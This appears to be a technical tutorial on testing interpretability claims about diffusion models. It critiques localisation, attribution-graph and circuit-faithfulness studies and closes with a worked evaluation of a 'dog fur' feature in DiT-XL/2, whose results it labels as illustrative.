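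Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether a layer is sufficient, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ when layers interact. For example, if two layers can each make an object red on their own, restoring one brings the red back, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the model needs both layers, restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting one removes the red. A researcher who runs only one of the tests can therefore mistake a layer that duplicates or depends on another for one that does nothing.

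In activation patching on a diffusion model, the clean and corrupted runs have different latents after the first step, so activations saved from the clean run also carry the layout of the clean picture. Some of the recovery may then come from copying that picture. To avoid this, a researcher can compute the clean activations on the corrupted run's own latent at each step, changing only the prompt to the clean one.

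### Which blocks of a diffusion transformer?

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for the blocks of PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX that bring a concept from the prompt into the image. For a text token $j$ and an image token $i$, they measure the attention contribution

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\|\sum_{h}\mathrm{attn}^h_{i,j}\,v^h_j\,W^h_o\Big\|_2,$$

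which is the length of the vector that token $j$ adds to token $i$, summed over attention heads $h$. Unlike a plain attention weight, it takes into account how much the token writes when the image attends to it. They average it over image tokens, prompts and seeds, then select the $K$ blocks with the highest scores.

The score alone shows only a correlation, so they test the selected blocks by changing the prompt those blocks receive. The selected blocks receive "a character walking through a desert", while the others receive "the Batman walking through a desert". If the selected blocks control whether Batman appears, he should disappear from the image. They choose the blocks on one set of prompts and test them on another. They use LLaVA, a vision-language model, to check whether the concept is present, and a separate style encoder to score artistic styles.

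Changing the prompt in four of PixArt-α's 28 blocks was enough to remove about 80% of the artists' styles. Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12. In FLUX, the same method removed characters, landmarks and celebrities more easily than animals, which Zarei and colleagues take as evidence that knowledge of animals is spread over more blocks.

To interpret a result like this, an evaluator needs the effect of changing $K$ random blocks, since 12 of 28 blocks is 43% of the network and almost any such set might remove a style. She also needs the score $s_{\text{neutral}}$ for images made with the neutral prompt in every block, because "an animal" will sometimes produce a black panther anyway. With the original score $s_0$ and the score $s_K$ after changing $K$ blocks, the share of the concept removed is

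$$\frac{s_0-s_K}{s_0-s_{\text{neutral}}}.$$

In FLUX, the text tokens also pass from block to block. Replacing them at block 10 changes the input to block 11 unless the original tokens are restored, so the report has to state whether they were. FLUX also feeds a summary of the prompt into every block's scales, shifts and gates. If that summary still contains "Batman", the selected blocks still receive some information about him.

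### Scoring components with gradients

Testing every component separately takes too long when each test requires a full generation. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, estimate the effects from gradients. If $J$ measures how strongly the model produces a concept and $w_i$ is a parameter, setting that parameter to zero lowers $J$ by about

$$w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

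A positive score means the parameter supports the concept, and a negative score means it works against the concept. Causal tracing can miss components with negative scores because it is designed to find layers that restore a concept.

To check the estimate, Nguyen and colleagues removed small random sets of parameters from Stable Diffusion 1.4 a thousand times and compared each real change in $J$ with the change predicted by summing the parameters' scores. They judge the estimate reliable. But erasing a concept involves removing the highest-scoring parameters, and the estimate can be less accurate for those. For example, if $J=w_1w_2$ and both parameters are 1, each has a score of 1. The predicted fall in $J$ from removing both is 2, but the real fall is 1. The check should therefore also include sets of the size and kind that the edit will remove.

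### Does localisation predict where an edit works?

The text encoder of early Stable Diffusion models is the best case for localisation. Basu and colleagues found a single causal layer in it, then built an editing method that changes only that layer. The method removes or updates a concept in under a second, with results comparable to those of fine-tuning.

Low tracing scores for individual layers are weak evidence that editing the whole group will fail. Basu and colleagues report that the U-Net's cross-attention layers are mostly not causal, yet they also cite concurrent work that removes concepts by editing those layers. A likely explanation is that each layer contributes only a small part of the concept. Restoring one of the 16 or so layers may then have too small an effect to notice, while editing all of them at once removes the concept.

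For diffusion transformers, Zarei and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the selected blocks taught a model new subjects better than fine-tuning all blocks, and interfered less with other content. This is useful in practice, but the improvement could come from training fewer weights rather than from selecting the right blocks. Fine-tuning the same number of low-scoring blocks would distinguish the two explanations.

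Suppressing two features that are active in the same places can also have different effects. Mazur and colleagues found features for reflections at layers 11 and 12 of FLUX.1[schnell] with similar activation maps, and suppressed each on 85 images. Suppressing the layer-11 feature weakened or removed the reflection in 44 images, and left the water or mirror intact in 38 of those (45% of all 85). Suppressing the layer-12 feature weakened or removed the reflection in 48 images, and left the surface intact in 18 of those (21% of all 85). Suppressing two other layer-11 features with very low attribution changed none of the images.

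A direct test would apply the same edit to each block in turn, keeping off-target change equal, and measure how well the edit's success correlates with the block's localisation score. PixArt has 28 blocks, so the correlation would have to exceed about 0.37 to be significant at the 5% level.

### What makes a circuit a good explanation

Unlike a list of layers, a circuit is meant to explain how the layers work together. Researchers judge a circuit by three standards. Let $F(C)$ be the model's score on some behaviour when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, and let $M$ be the whole model.

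- Faithfulness means that the circuit reproduces the behaviour: $F(C)\approx F(M)$.
- Completeness means that the circuit leaves out nothing the model uses. Removing any part $K$ of the circuit should do the same damage to the circuit and to the model: $F(C\setminus K)\approx F(M\setminus K)$.
- Minimality means that the circuit has no spare parts, so that every component affects the behaviour in at least some test.

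Suppose a model can make a dress red through either path A or path B alone. Path A is faithful and has no unnecessary parts, but it isn't complete, because the full model still makes the dress red through B when A is removed. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed FLUX's red feature in the earlier experiment, 43.8% of the images stayed red, so that feature can't be a complete circuit for red.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, apply these standards unusually strictly, although to small language models trained to have few connections. They search for the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed loss when everything else is replaced with its mean activation, then check the reverse by deleting only the circuit. One circuit, which chooses the closing quotation mark in Python code, has 12 nodes and nine connections. Another counts nested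 brackets by averaging over the text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the full model would fail on long lists. The model did fail, which is stronger evidence than another test on the original examples.

A circuit's connections need testing as well as its components. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two ways of evaluating a language-model circuit. The first keeps only the connections listed in the circuit, and the second keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has a listed one. The second method made circuits seem up to 85 percentage points more accurate.

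### A score for images

In a language model, $F$ is usually the difference between the logits (scores before the softmax) of the right and wrong words, which can be computed in one pass through the model. An image model has no single output for "red" and takes several passes to make a picture.

The nearest equivalent at one denoising step is the model's prediction of the noise or velocity. Let $v_r$ and $v_g$ be its predictions for "red dress" and "grey dress" from the same noisy latent. For any prediction $v$ from an ablated model,

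$$m(v)=\frac{(v-v_g)\cdot(v_r-v_g)}{\|v_r-v_g\|^2}$$

is 0 when $v$ matches the grey prediction and 1 when it matches the red one. The length of the part of $v-v_g$ perpendicular to $v_r-v_g$ measures what else has changed. This score is cheap and has a gradient, but it covers only one step. To make a claim about the finished dress, she still has to generate whole images and measure their hue or have people label them.

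The attribution graphs of Mazur and colleagues explain only one feature's preactivation, its value before the ReLU function sets negative values to zero. The graphs cover blocks 0 to 15 of FLUX.1[schnell] but not the last three double-stream blocks or any of the 38 single-stream blocks, so even a perfect graph wouldn't explain how the feature affects the picture.

### How much an attribution graph explains

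Mazur and colleagues built the graphs from transcoders, which did about as well as SAEs at equal L0 in the earlier comparison. The transcoders still have substantial error on image tokens. The block-6 transcoder has a normalised error of 0.283 with 138 active features, so it explains about 72% of the variance. Errors for text tokens are far lower, between 0.001 and 0.011, but FLUX pads every prompt to 512 tokens and most of the text positions in the data are padding, so errors on real words could be higher. When all 32 transcoders replaced their MLPs, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals. The images kept their composition and main objects but differed in fine detail.

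These errors reappear in the graphs. The table shows how the contributions flowing directly into the target feature divide up, on average, after pruning.

| Source | 51 image-token targets | 35 text-token targets |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier features | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Error terms | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| Input embeddings | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| Dropped by thresholds | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Removed by pruning | 4.4% | 5.8% |

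The error terms combine what the transcoders failed to reconstruct with contributions from features that the search had not expanded when its time ran out. For an image feature such as "red fabric", a graph therefore attributes about 46% of the preactivation to named features one step back. If earlier features explained the same share of those, two steps would account for about 21%.

The sum in a graph is correct by construction, so it can't show that the graph describes the real model. To test whether it does, Mazur and colleagues took 30 influential features from each graph, ablated them one at a time in the original model and measured the change in the other 29. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. They compare the 0.68 with 0.72 for a related test in a language model.

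This test uses absolute values, so it doesn't check whether effects marked negative in the graph are negative. The sign matters for one of the paper's most interesting claims, that a text feature active on the word "dog" suppresses cat features. On prompts for dogs, inverting this feature alone produced no cats in 36 images, suppressing the dog features alone produced one, and doing both produced 13. But the combined edit used different strengths from the single edits, and Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't isolate the effect of the suppressing feature. The experiment lacks a condition that suppresses only the dog features, at the weaker strength.

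### When the text features matter

Mazur and colleagues drew a graph for each of 20 image features at each of the four denoising steps. The share of attribution from text tokens fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. If the graphs are right, changing text features should have an effect only in the early steps.

They tested this by suppressing the text features for "cat" on 12 prompts with three seeds each. Suppression at steps 0 and 1 removed the cat from 72.2% of the 36 images, while suppression at steps 2 and 3 removed it from none. The 95% upper confidence limit for zero out of 36 is about 8%, or somewhat higher because the images share prompts. The result strongly supports the prediction, although suppression may have changed the activations less in the later steps if the features were weaker there.

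The word "suppress" could mislead here, because the edits multiply a feature's activation by a number $\alpha$. Ordinary ablation sets $\alpha$ to 0, but these edits set it to −30, which turns a contribution of 1 into −30. An edit this strong shows that the features can remove a cat, but testing whether the model can draw one without them would require $\alpha=0$.

### The comparison at an equal budget

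The most useful experiment in the paper tests whether graphs are a better way to choose features than simpler rules. On prompts such as "a white stop sign", suppressing the red image feature together with three text features from its graph often produced the requested colour, but suppressing four features might work better than suppressing one whichever features are added. Mazur and colleagues therefore kept the red feature and the strength ($\alpha=-80$) fixed and changed only how they chose the other three features. Each condition has 240 images, from eight prompts and 30 seeds.

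| Companion features | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Picked from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph set gave the requested colour in 197 images and the co-activation set (the third row) in 184. The combined rate is 79.4%, so if all the images were independent, the difference would have a standard error of

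$$\sqrt{0.794\times0.206\times\frac{2}{240}}\approx0.037.$$

The difference of 0.054 is about 1.5 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Mazur and colleagues also report that it isn't significant. They instead claim an advantage in precision, because the graph set destroyed fewer objects.

The images aren't independent, so the difference in destroyed objects (33 against 52) may not be significant, even though it is 2.3 standard errors by the same calculation. The graph set destroyed "a blue strawberry on a white plate" with all 30 seeds, but only three of the 210 objects from the other seven prompts. Averages like these depend heavily on which eight prompts are in the test.

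The conditions share prompts and seeds, so a better analysis would calculate the difference between conditions for each prompt and treat the eight differences as the data. A sign test would then be significant only if all eight differences had the same sign, since seven out of eight gives a p-value of 0.07. More prompts with fewer seeds would have made better use of the same 240 images.

Two other choices may favour the graph. Three of the eight prompts come from the earlier experiment, where the same graph set gave the right colour for 26 to 30 of 30 seeds. If those prompts had the same results again, the success rate on the five new prompts was about 75%, up from 48% without any edit. A person also picked the graph features after studying the graph, whereas the other rules are automatic, so some of the advantage could come from that person's judgement. A fairer comparison would let someone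 pick three features from a long list ranked by co-activation.

### Labels, selection and repeats

The blind labelling described earlier covered 4,099 pairs of images from ten experiments. The kappa of 0.71 to 0.80 comes from the five experiments that three people rated. Only one person rated the colour comparison, so there is no measure of human agreement for its results.

Mazur and colleagues then had a vision-language model relabel everything. Its labels matched the person's on 88% of the colour images, but they showed a difference of only 2.5 percentage points in destroyed objects, which isn't significant. The disagreement was much larger in an experiment on baseball bats, where people labelled the bat as turned into a plain stick by one edit in 87.5% of images, compared with 37.5% for the model. The direction of the result was the same with both sets of labels, but its size was not.

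The examples also came from the exploratory search described earlier. The chosen features may not be typical, so the success rates can't be used to estimate how often a new graph will lead to a working edit. Each graph took about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU, or roughly 100 GPU hours for all 150 or so. A test on a random sample of features is therefore feasible.

Repeats on two other models used only the vision-language model's labels and only images that it judged red before the edit.

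| Model | Images | Requested colour, graph / co-activation | Object destroyed, graph / co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[dev] | 83 | 81.9% / 62.7% | 7.2% / 31.3% |
| SD3.5-medium | 99 | 65.7% / 41.4% | 33.3% / 57.6% |

The graph set did better on both, and by a wider margin than on FLUX.1[schnell]. On SD3.5-medium, however, it destroyed a third of the objects. The shift in attribution from text to image tokens was also weaker on that model. At the last noise level tested, image tokens accounted for 63.9% of the attribution, compared with about 94% in both FLUX models.

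The SD3.5 graphs are also less reliable. Even before pruning, the contributions in the median graph missed the total they should add up to by 42.6%, partly because the totals are small. The image-token transcoders have between 867 and 2,986 active features per token, which is hardly sparse when the activations have only 1,536 channels. Retuning the sparsity penalty for SD3.5 would have made the repeat more informative.

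### When the faithfulness score prefers a worse circuit

None of these experiments measures the faithfulness of a whole circuit in the usual way, by ablating everything outside it. Results from language models give some reason for caution about doing so. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They scored faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. On separate prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the right kind of answer, which for most tasks meant the full model's own answer. They call a pair misranked when the circuit with the higher faithfulness score gives the right kind of answer less often.

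Faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs of circuits found by four automatic methods on four tasks, depending on the method. Some disagreement is expected, because probabilities can move closer while the top answer changes, and 100 prompts per measure leave room for chance, but these reasons are less likely to explain larger reversals.

How well faithfulness ranked circuits depended heavily on the type of ablation. In one task, where the model has to complete a year so that it is later than another, Geng and colleagues made alternative circuits by swapping components in and out of a published one. When they replaced the activations outside each circuit with activations from another prompt (resampling), faithfulness misranked 4.4% of circuit pairs. When they replaced them with zeros, it misranked 53.4%, no better than chance, and the circuit wrongly ranked higher was on average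 25.5 percentage points less accurate.

Replacing activations with zeros sometimes works better than replacing them with their means. On a name-prediction task, comparisons with the published circuit were wrong in 3.9% of cases with zeros and 33.9% with means. Resampling did well overall, but it had an advantage because Geng and colleagues also used it to measure accuracy on the separate prompts.

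Their explanation is that ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components. A circuit can then score well because it handles unusual inputs rather than because it works like the full model. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong preference in 96 of 100 selected cases of persistent misranking. Because the cases were selected, 96% isn't a general rate, but the changed inputs clearly contributed to these failures. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise warn that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Their software reports several checks instead of one score.

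The same problem could be worse in a diffusion transformer, where activations change with the timestep and carry the layout of a particular image. A mean over all timesteps may resemble no real activation, and activations from another image bring in that image's layout. For the "red fabric" circuit, the researcher can take replacement activations from the "grey dress" prompt at the same timestep and on the same noisy latent, which changes little besides the colour. She should then repeat the ranking using a separate mean for each timestep. If the two rankings differ, she can generate full images from new prompts with each candidate circuit and compare the hue of the dresses.

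## A complete evaluation worked through on DiT-XL/2

DiT-XL/2 takes an ImageNet class label instead of a prompt, and there is no class for red fabric. This example therefore uses a different claim, that a feature in block 14 represents dog fur and causes the model to generate it. The recording set-up and all results credited to a paper are real, but the researcher's findings about her own dictionary, including its features 318 and 7204, are invented for illustration.

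She first splits the claim into parts that can fail separately. For each part, she writes down the result that would make her stop before she generates any images. Other thresholds would also be defensible, provided she fixed them in advance.

### Recording set-up and budget

Yeung and colleagues generated 256×256 images without guidance, using 25 steps of the deterministic sampler DDIM. At steps 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25 (timesteps 960, 720, 480, 240 and 0), they recorded the update from the 14th of the model's 28 blocks, a vector of 1,152 numbers for each of the 256 patch tokens. They used 10,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing.

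The training set contains $10{,}000\times256\times5=12.8$ million vectors. At 16 bits per number, that takes

$$12.8\times10^6\times1152\times2\ \text{bytes}\approx29.5\ \text{GB},$$

and the test set takes another 5.9 GB. Recording all 25 steps would raise the training set to 147 GB, and recording all 28 blocks at the five timesteps would raise it to 826 GB.

Keeping only 16 tokens per image would let 29.5 GB hold activations from 160,000 images instead of 10,000. This uses the disk better because tokens from the same image are correlated, but generating the images takes 16 times as long. Huang and colleagues trained TIDE on a random sixteenth of PixArt's tokens without changing its squared error on held-out images. The test images need all their tokens because she will compare their activations with outlines of the dog.

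For the dictionary, she copies the timestep-conditioned SAE that Yeung and colleagues trained as a comparison for ReSAE. It has 13,248 features, with ten active per token at each timestep, and an EV of 0.57, compared with 0.59 for ReSAE. She prefers it to ReSAE because she wants to ablate features during generation, and ReSAE can't encode anything until the run has finished.

She trained the dictionary on five timesteps, but her edits will run at all 25. She therefore measures EV at timestep 600, halfway between the recorded timesteps 480 and 720, once with the conditioning for each. If the higher EV is more than 0.05 below the EV at the recorded timesteps, she stops and records more timesteps.

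The largest cost in images is a screening round for interventions. She tests 50 candidate features, each with two control directions, at five strengths and with 100 seeds:

$$50\times3\times5\times100=75{,}000\ \text{images}.$$

She also needs 100 unedited images, which all the features can share. Peebles and Xie report 118.6 Gflops for one pass through DiT-XL/2. This is roughly the number of multiply-adds, which GPU makers count as two operations each, so 25 steps take about 6 trillion operations. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish the screening in about 75 minutes, plus the time to decode and score the images.

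Generating images without guidance takes half the computation, but the images are worse. Peebles and Xie report an FID of 9.62 without guidance and 2.27 with a guidance scale of 1.5, using 250 steps. If her claim is to cover guided images, she has to repeat the final tests with guidance and say how she applied it. Peebles and Xie guided only three of the latent's four channels, and found that a scale of 1.5 on three channels gives about the same FID as 1.375 on all four.

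### What the class label changes

Class labels make several tests easier. She knows what each image is supposed to show without writing captions, and an ImageNet classifier can check whether it does. But DiT-XL/2 has no text tokens, so she can't compare her feature with a heat map for the word "fur". Peebles and Xie tried a version that adds the label and the timestep as two extra tokens, which would have let her plot a heat map for the label token. After 400,000 training steps, its FID was nearly twice that of adaLN-Zero, the design they kept.

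Because adaLN-Zero treats all patches alike, a block can get from the label the information that the picture contains a dog, but not where the dog is. Information about which patches should show fur must be in the patch tokens, so they are a good place to look for a fur feature.

The same design can hide the feature's effect. Blocks 15 to 28 each receive the label again, so if she removes "dog fur" from the patch tokens after block 14, the later blocks may put it back. Her dictionary doesn't cover this route because it describes only the patch tokens, not the conditioning vector (the sum of the class and timestep embeddings).

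*A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conditioning vectors of different classes in DiT have an average cosine similarity of 0.90, and that in five later models the average is 0.98 to 0.99. The classes could still differ greatly, because every vector also contains the same timestep embedding. If the timestep part had nine times the squared length of the class part, unrelated classes would also have a cosine similarity of 0.90. To compare classes, she should subtract the timestep embedding first.

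To remove the label, she can use the null label that DiT learned for guidance. She shouldn't set entries of this vector to zero. In REPA, one of the later models, zeroing the eight largest of the 1,152 entries raised FID from 7.2 to 523.8.

### Does the dictionary keep what block 14 adds?

She generates 1,000 images of dogs three times from the same noise: normally, with block 14's update replaced by its reconstruction, and with the update replaced by its mean for that timestep. In this illustrative example, a classifier identifies the correct breed in 70% of the normal images, 66% of those with the reconstruction and 48% of those with the mean. The dictionary therefore recovers 18 of the 22 percentage points that the block contributes to this score, or 82%.

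Two results would have ended the evaluation here. If the 95% interval for the loss had reached ten percentage points, she would have needed a better dictionary. If the mean update had done no harm, she couldn't have used the test to distinguish a good dictionary from a useless one, and would have moved to another block. This can happen with updates because the residual stream still contains everything the first 13 blocks added.

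She may still have missed some fur features, because the dictionary leaves 43% of the variance unexplained and some of that could concern fur.

### Does the feature mean dog fur?

She picks as candidates the 50 features that best separate furred dogs from other animals in the training images. These include features 318 and 7204. Both have enough activating images, score well on coherence and on intruder tests, and reappear when she retrains the dictionary with two other seeds (illustrative).

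ImageNet is unusually good for testing the label "dog fur". It has 118 dog breeds, one of which, the Mexican hairless, has almost no fur. It also has cats, wolves, bears and a class for fur coats. If she spreads the 2,000 test images evenly over the 1,000 classes, she gets two images of each of the 117 furred breeds, or 234. She generates another 400 images from 20 classes of other furry things. People then check all 634 images, because the unguided model sometimes generates something other than the requested class, and images from a class such as "dogsled" would include dogs.

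| Feature (illustrative results) | Active on furred dogs | Active on other fur |
|---|---|---|
| 318 | 206 of 234 (88%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |
| 7204 | 211 of 234 (90%) | 18 of 400 (4.5%) |

She had decided to drop the label for any feature whose 95% interval went below 75% in the first column or above 15% in the second. Both features pass, and 7204 does slightly better.

By block 14, attention has already mixed information across patches, so a feature can be active on a patch of fur because of something elsewhere in the picture. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a "roaring face" feature in CLIP's image encoder that depends on eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. They recommend tracing which input patches drive a feature, then inserting those patches to see whether the feature activates.

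She can run a similar test by swapping patches between two noisy latents at the same timestep. Feature 318 retains 80% of its activation when she keeps the dog's coat and replaces everything else, but only 15% when she replaces just the coat (illustrative figures). The opposite result would have meant that the feature responds to dogs' faces and merely appears on their coats, and she would have had to drop "fur" from the label.

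Top examples may also be too crude to identify what a feature represents when so many breeds look similar. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found this for SAE features on fine-grained categories in *From Activation to Intervention*. They got clearer interpretations by raising and lowering a feature and decoding the result into an image. With a diffusion model, the interventions in the next test produce such images anyway. If raising feature 318 only made short coats longer, "long dog fur" would be a better label, and she would have to test that label on new images.

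### Does adding the feature produce fur?

The Mexican hairless also provides a demanding causal test. She generates images with this breed's label, adding the feature's decoder direction inside the dog's outline at every step. If the feature produces fur, fur should appear even though the label is for a hairless breed.

She first chooses a unit for the strengths. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that a few channels in DiT-XL have extremely large values on every patch and in every layer. These channels inflate the length of the activations, as the channel with a mean of 100 did in the earlier examples. She therefore measures strength relative to the activations' typical distance from their mean.

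In the screening round, each feature has two controls: a random direction with the same covariance as the activations, and a feature for something else, such as feathers. She draws a new random direction for each candidate, which shows how much the effects of random directions vary. The 75,000 images are too many to inspect by hand, so she scores them by how much of the classifier's probability moves from "Mexican hairless" to the furred breeds. The score is crude because a change in ear shape could also move it, so she uses it only to choose one strength and decide which features to test further.

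Feature 318 does well in the screening. Feature 7204 doesn't beat its controls at any of the five strengths, but she keeps it because it had the better result on meaning. She uses 200 new seeds and one fixed strength for the final test. Three people, who don't know which images she edited, choose among "fur", "no fur" and "no recognisable dog".

| Added to the Mexican hairless (illustrative results) | Fur | No recognisable dog |
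|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 1% |
| Random direction, a new one for each seed | 5% | 3% |
| Feature for feathers | 6% | 4% |
| Difference between furred and hairless dogs | 69% | 4% |
| Feature 318 | 62% | 5% |
| Feature 7204 | 7% | 3% |

Her rule was to give up the claim if the 95% interval for the feature's advantage over the better control had a lower limit below 20 percentage points. Feature 318 has an advantage of 56 points, with an interval from 49 to 63. Feature 7204 has an advantage of one point, with an interval from −4 to 6, so its evaluation stops here.

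The fourth row makes this negative result convincing. Adding the average difference between furred and hairless dogs at block 14 gives 69% of the dogs fur, so an edit there can produce fur that the raters can see, but editing feature 7204 doesn't. The feature may only respond to fur that earlier blocks have already determined. She can still report it as a good detector of dog fur, but not as a feature that produces it.

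Feature 318 needs one more check because of the channels with extreme values. Gan and colleagues set these channels to zero in one layer of Stable Diffusion 3. The objects, colours and layout stayed the same, but fine details such as hair deteriorated. They measured this with general preference and aesthetic scores, so the evidence for a loss of detail in particular comes mainly from the example images. But if feature 318 worked mostly through these channels, it might control sharpness in general. She sets the channels to zero in the feature's decoder direction, rescales it to its original length and repeats the test. Fur appears on 59% of the dogs instead of 62% (illustrative), so the effect doesn't depend on those channels.

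### Does the model need the feature?

To test whether the model depends on feature 318, she ablates it in 200 images of furred breeds and has people count the dogs that no longer have a normal coat. Because blocks 15 to 28 receive the label again, she repeats the test with the null label in those blocks.

| Change (illustrative results) | No normal coat |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Ablate the feature for feathers | 4% |
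| Ablate feature 318 | 18% |
| Null label in blocks 15 to 28 | 11% |
| Ablate feature 318 and use the null label in blocks 15 to 28 | 47% |

She had decided to call the feature necessary only if ablating it ruined the coat in more than half of the images. It did so in only 18%, so she drops necessity from her claim. The feature may fail this test because later blocks can use the label to restore fur that is missing from the patch tokens. That would explain why the two changes together, shown in the last row, do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Without the last two rows, she might have concluded that the feature hardly matters.

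### When and where does it act?

Feature 318 is most active at timestep 480, which is step 13, so she predicts that it acts mainly in steps 11 to 15. She repeats the Mexican hairless test five times, each time adding the feature in a different window of five consecutive steps. The shares of dogs with fur are 5%, 14%, 38%, 17% and 4% (illustrative). The middle window leads the next best by 21 points, with an interval from 12 to 30. If the interval had included zero, she would have made no claim about timing. Adding the feathers feature instead gives between 3% and 6% in every window. Analyzing when the feature's activation changes wouldn't have been enough, because in the class-switch test on this model the size of the change alone predicted the timing best.

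The last part of the claim is that the model handles dog fur in block 14. To test this, she gives one block the label "Mexican hairless" and the other 27 the label "golden retriever". She repeats this for each of the 28 blocks, using 100 seeds per block, for 2,800 images in all. The classifier labels 2% of the images as Mexican hairless when block 14 is the changed block, and 0% to 5% for the other blocks (illustrative). Block 14's result is within the range of the others, so she makes no claim about location. Changing a single block may have too little effect to detect when the other 27 still have the right label. Changing four neighbouring blocks at a time would be a more sensitive test. She also makes no claim about a circuit, which would need a separate evaluation.

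These follow-up tests need far fewer images than the screening, but people have to look at most of them. Including the check of the 634 test images, three raters each judge about 5,000 images. At five seconds per image, the raters work 21 hours in total, while the screening takes a little over an hour of GPU time.

### Changes for FLUX and SD3.5

With a text-to-image model, she uses prompts such as "a photo of a hairless dog" instead of class labels. She no longer has the 118 ready-made breeds, so she has to write her own near misses. She also has to use several phrasings and check more carefully what each image shows, but she can compare the feature with a heat map for the word "fur".

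Storage requirements grow quickly. According to Mazur and colleagues, FLUX has 1,024 image tokens and 512 text tokens at a resolution of 512×512. Each token has 3,072 numbers, so recording one block at four steps for 10,000 images takes about 252 GB for the image tokens alone, or 377 GB with the text tokens. Keeping a sixteenth of the image tokens reduces the 252 GB to about 16 GB.

The test with the null label is more complicated on SD3.5. *Quality-Aware Modulation for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes how SD3.5 adds a summary of the prompt to the timestep embedding, as DiT does with the class embedding, but the image tokens also attend to the text tokens. So she has to change both the summary and the text tokens to remove "dog" from the later blocks.

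Some details depend on the model version. In FLUX.1[dev], the guidance scale is an input to the normalisation layers, so she should record and test at the same scale, or check EV again after changing it. In SD3.5-medium, 13 of the 24 blocks have a second attention layer that only image tokens use. An edit or heat map that covers only the joint attention misses the information that passes between patches in that second layer.

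The channels with extreme values need the same precautions. Gan and colleagues found that channel 810 in Stable Diffusion 3 had the largest value, about 150, for each of 1,000 prompts. She can therefore identify these channels once and reuse the list. Their values grow as denoising proceeds, so she has to set the edit strength separately for each step.

### The reporting table

The table below shows illustrative results for the whole evaluation. The intervals treat images as independent and ignore pairing, to keep the arithmetic simple. A real report should resample breeds or seeds instead.

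| Claim | Test | Control | Sample | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dictionary keeps what block 14 adds | Correct breed after splicing | Mean update: 48% | 1,000 dogs | 66%, down from 70% | Loss of 0 to 8 points |
| 318 is active on dog fur | Share of furred dogs with the feature active | Other fur: 6% (4% to 9%) | 234 dogs, 400 others | 88% | 83% to 92% |
| 7204 is active on dog fur | Same | Other fur: 4.5% (3% to 7%) | 234 dogs, 400 others | 90% | 86% to 93% |
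| Adding 318 produces fur | Fur on the Mexican hairless | Feathers feature: 6% | 200 seeds | 62% | Gain of 49 to 63 points |
| Adding 7204 produces fur | Same | Feathers feature: 6% | 200 seeds | 7%: not supported | −4 to 6 points |
| The model needs 318 | Coat lost after ablation | Feathers feature: 4% | 200 dogs | 18%: not supported | Gain of 8 to 20 points |
| 318 acts in steps 11 to 15 | Fur when added in five steps only | Next best window: 17% | 200 seeds | 38% | Lead of 12 to 30 points |
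| Block 14 handles dog fur | Different label in one block | Other blocks: 0% to 5% | 100 seeds per block | 2%: not supported | 1% to 7% |
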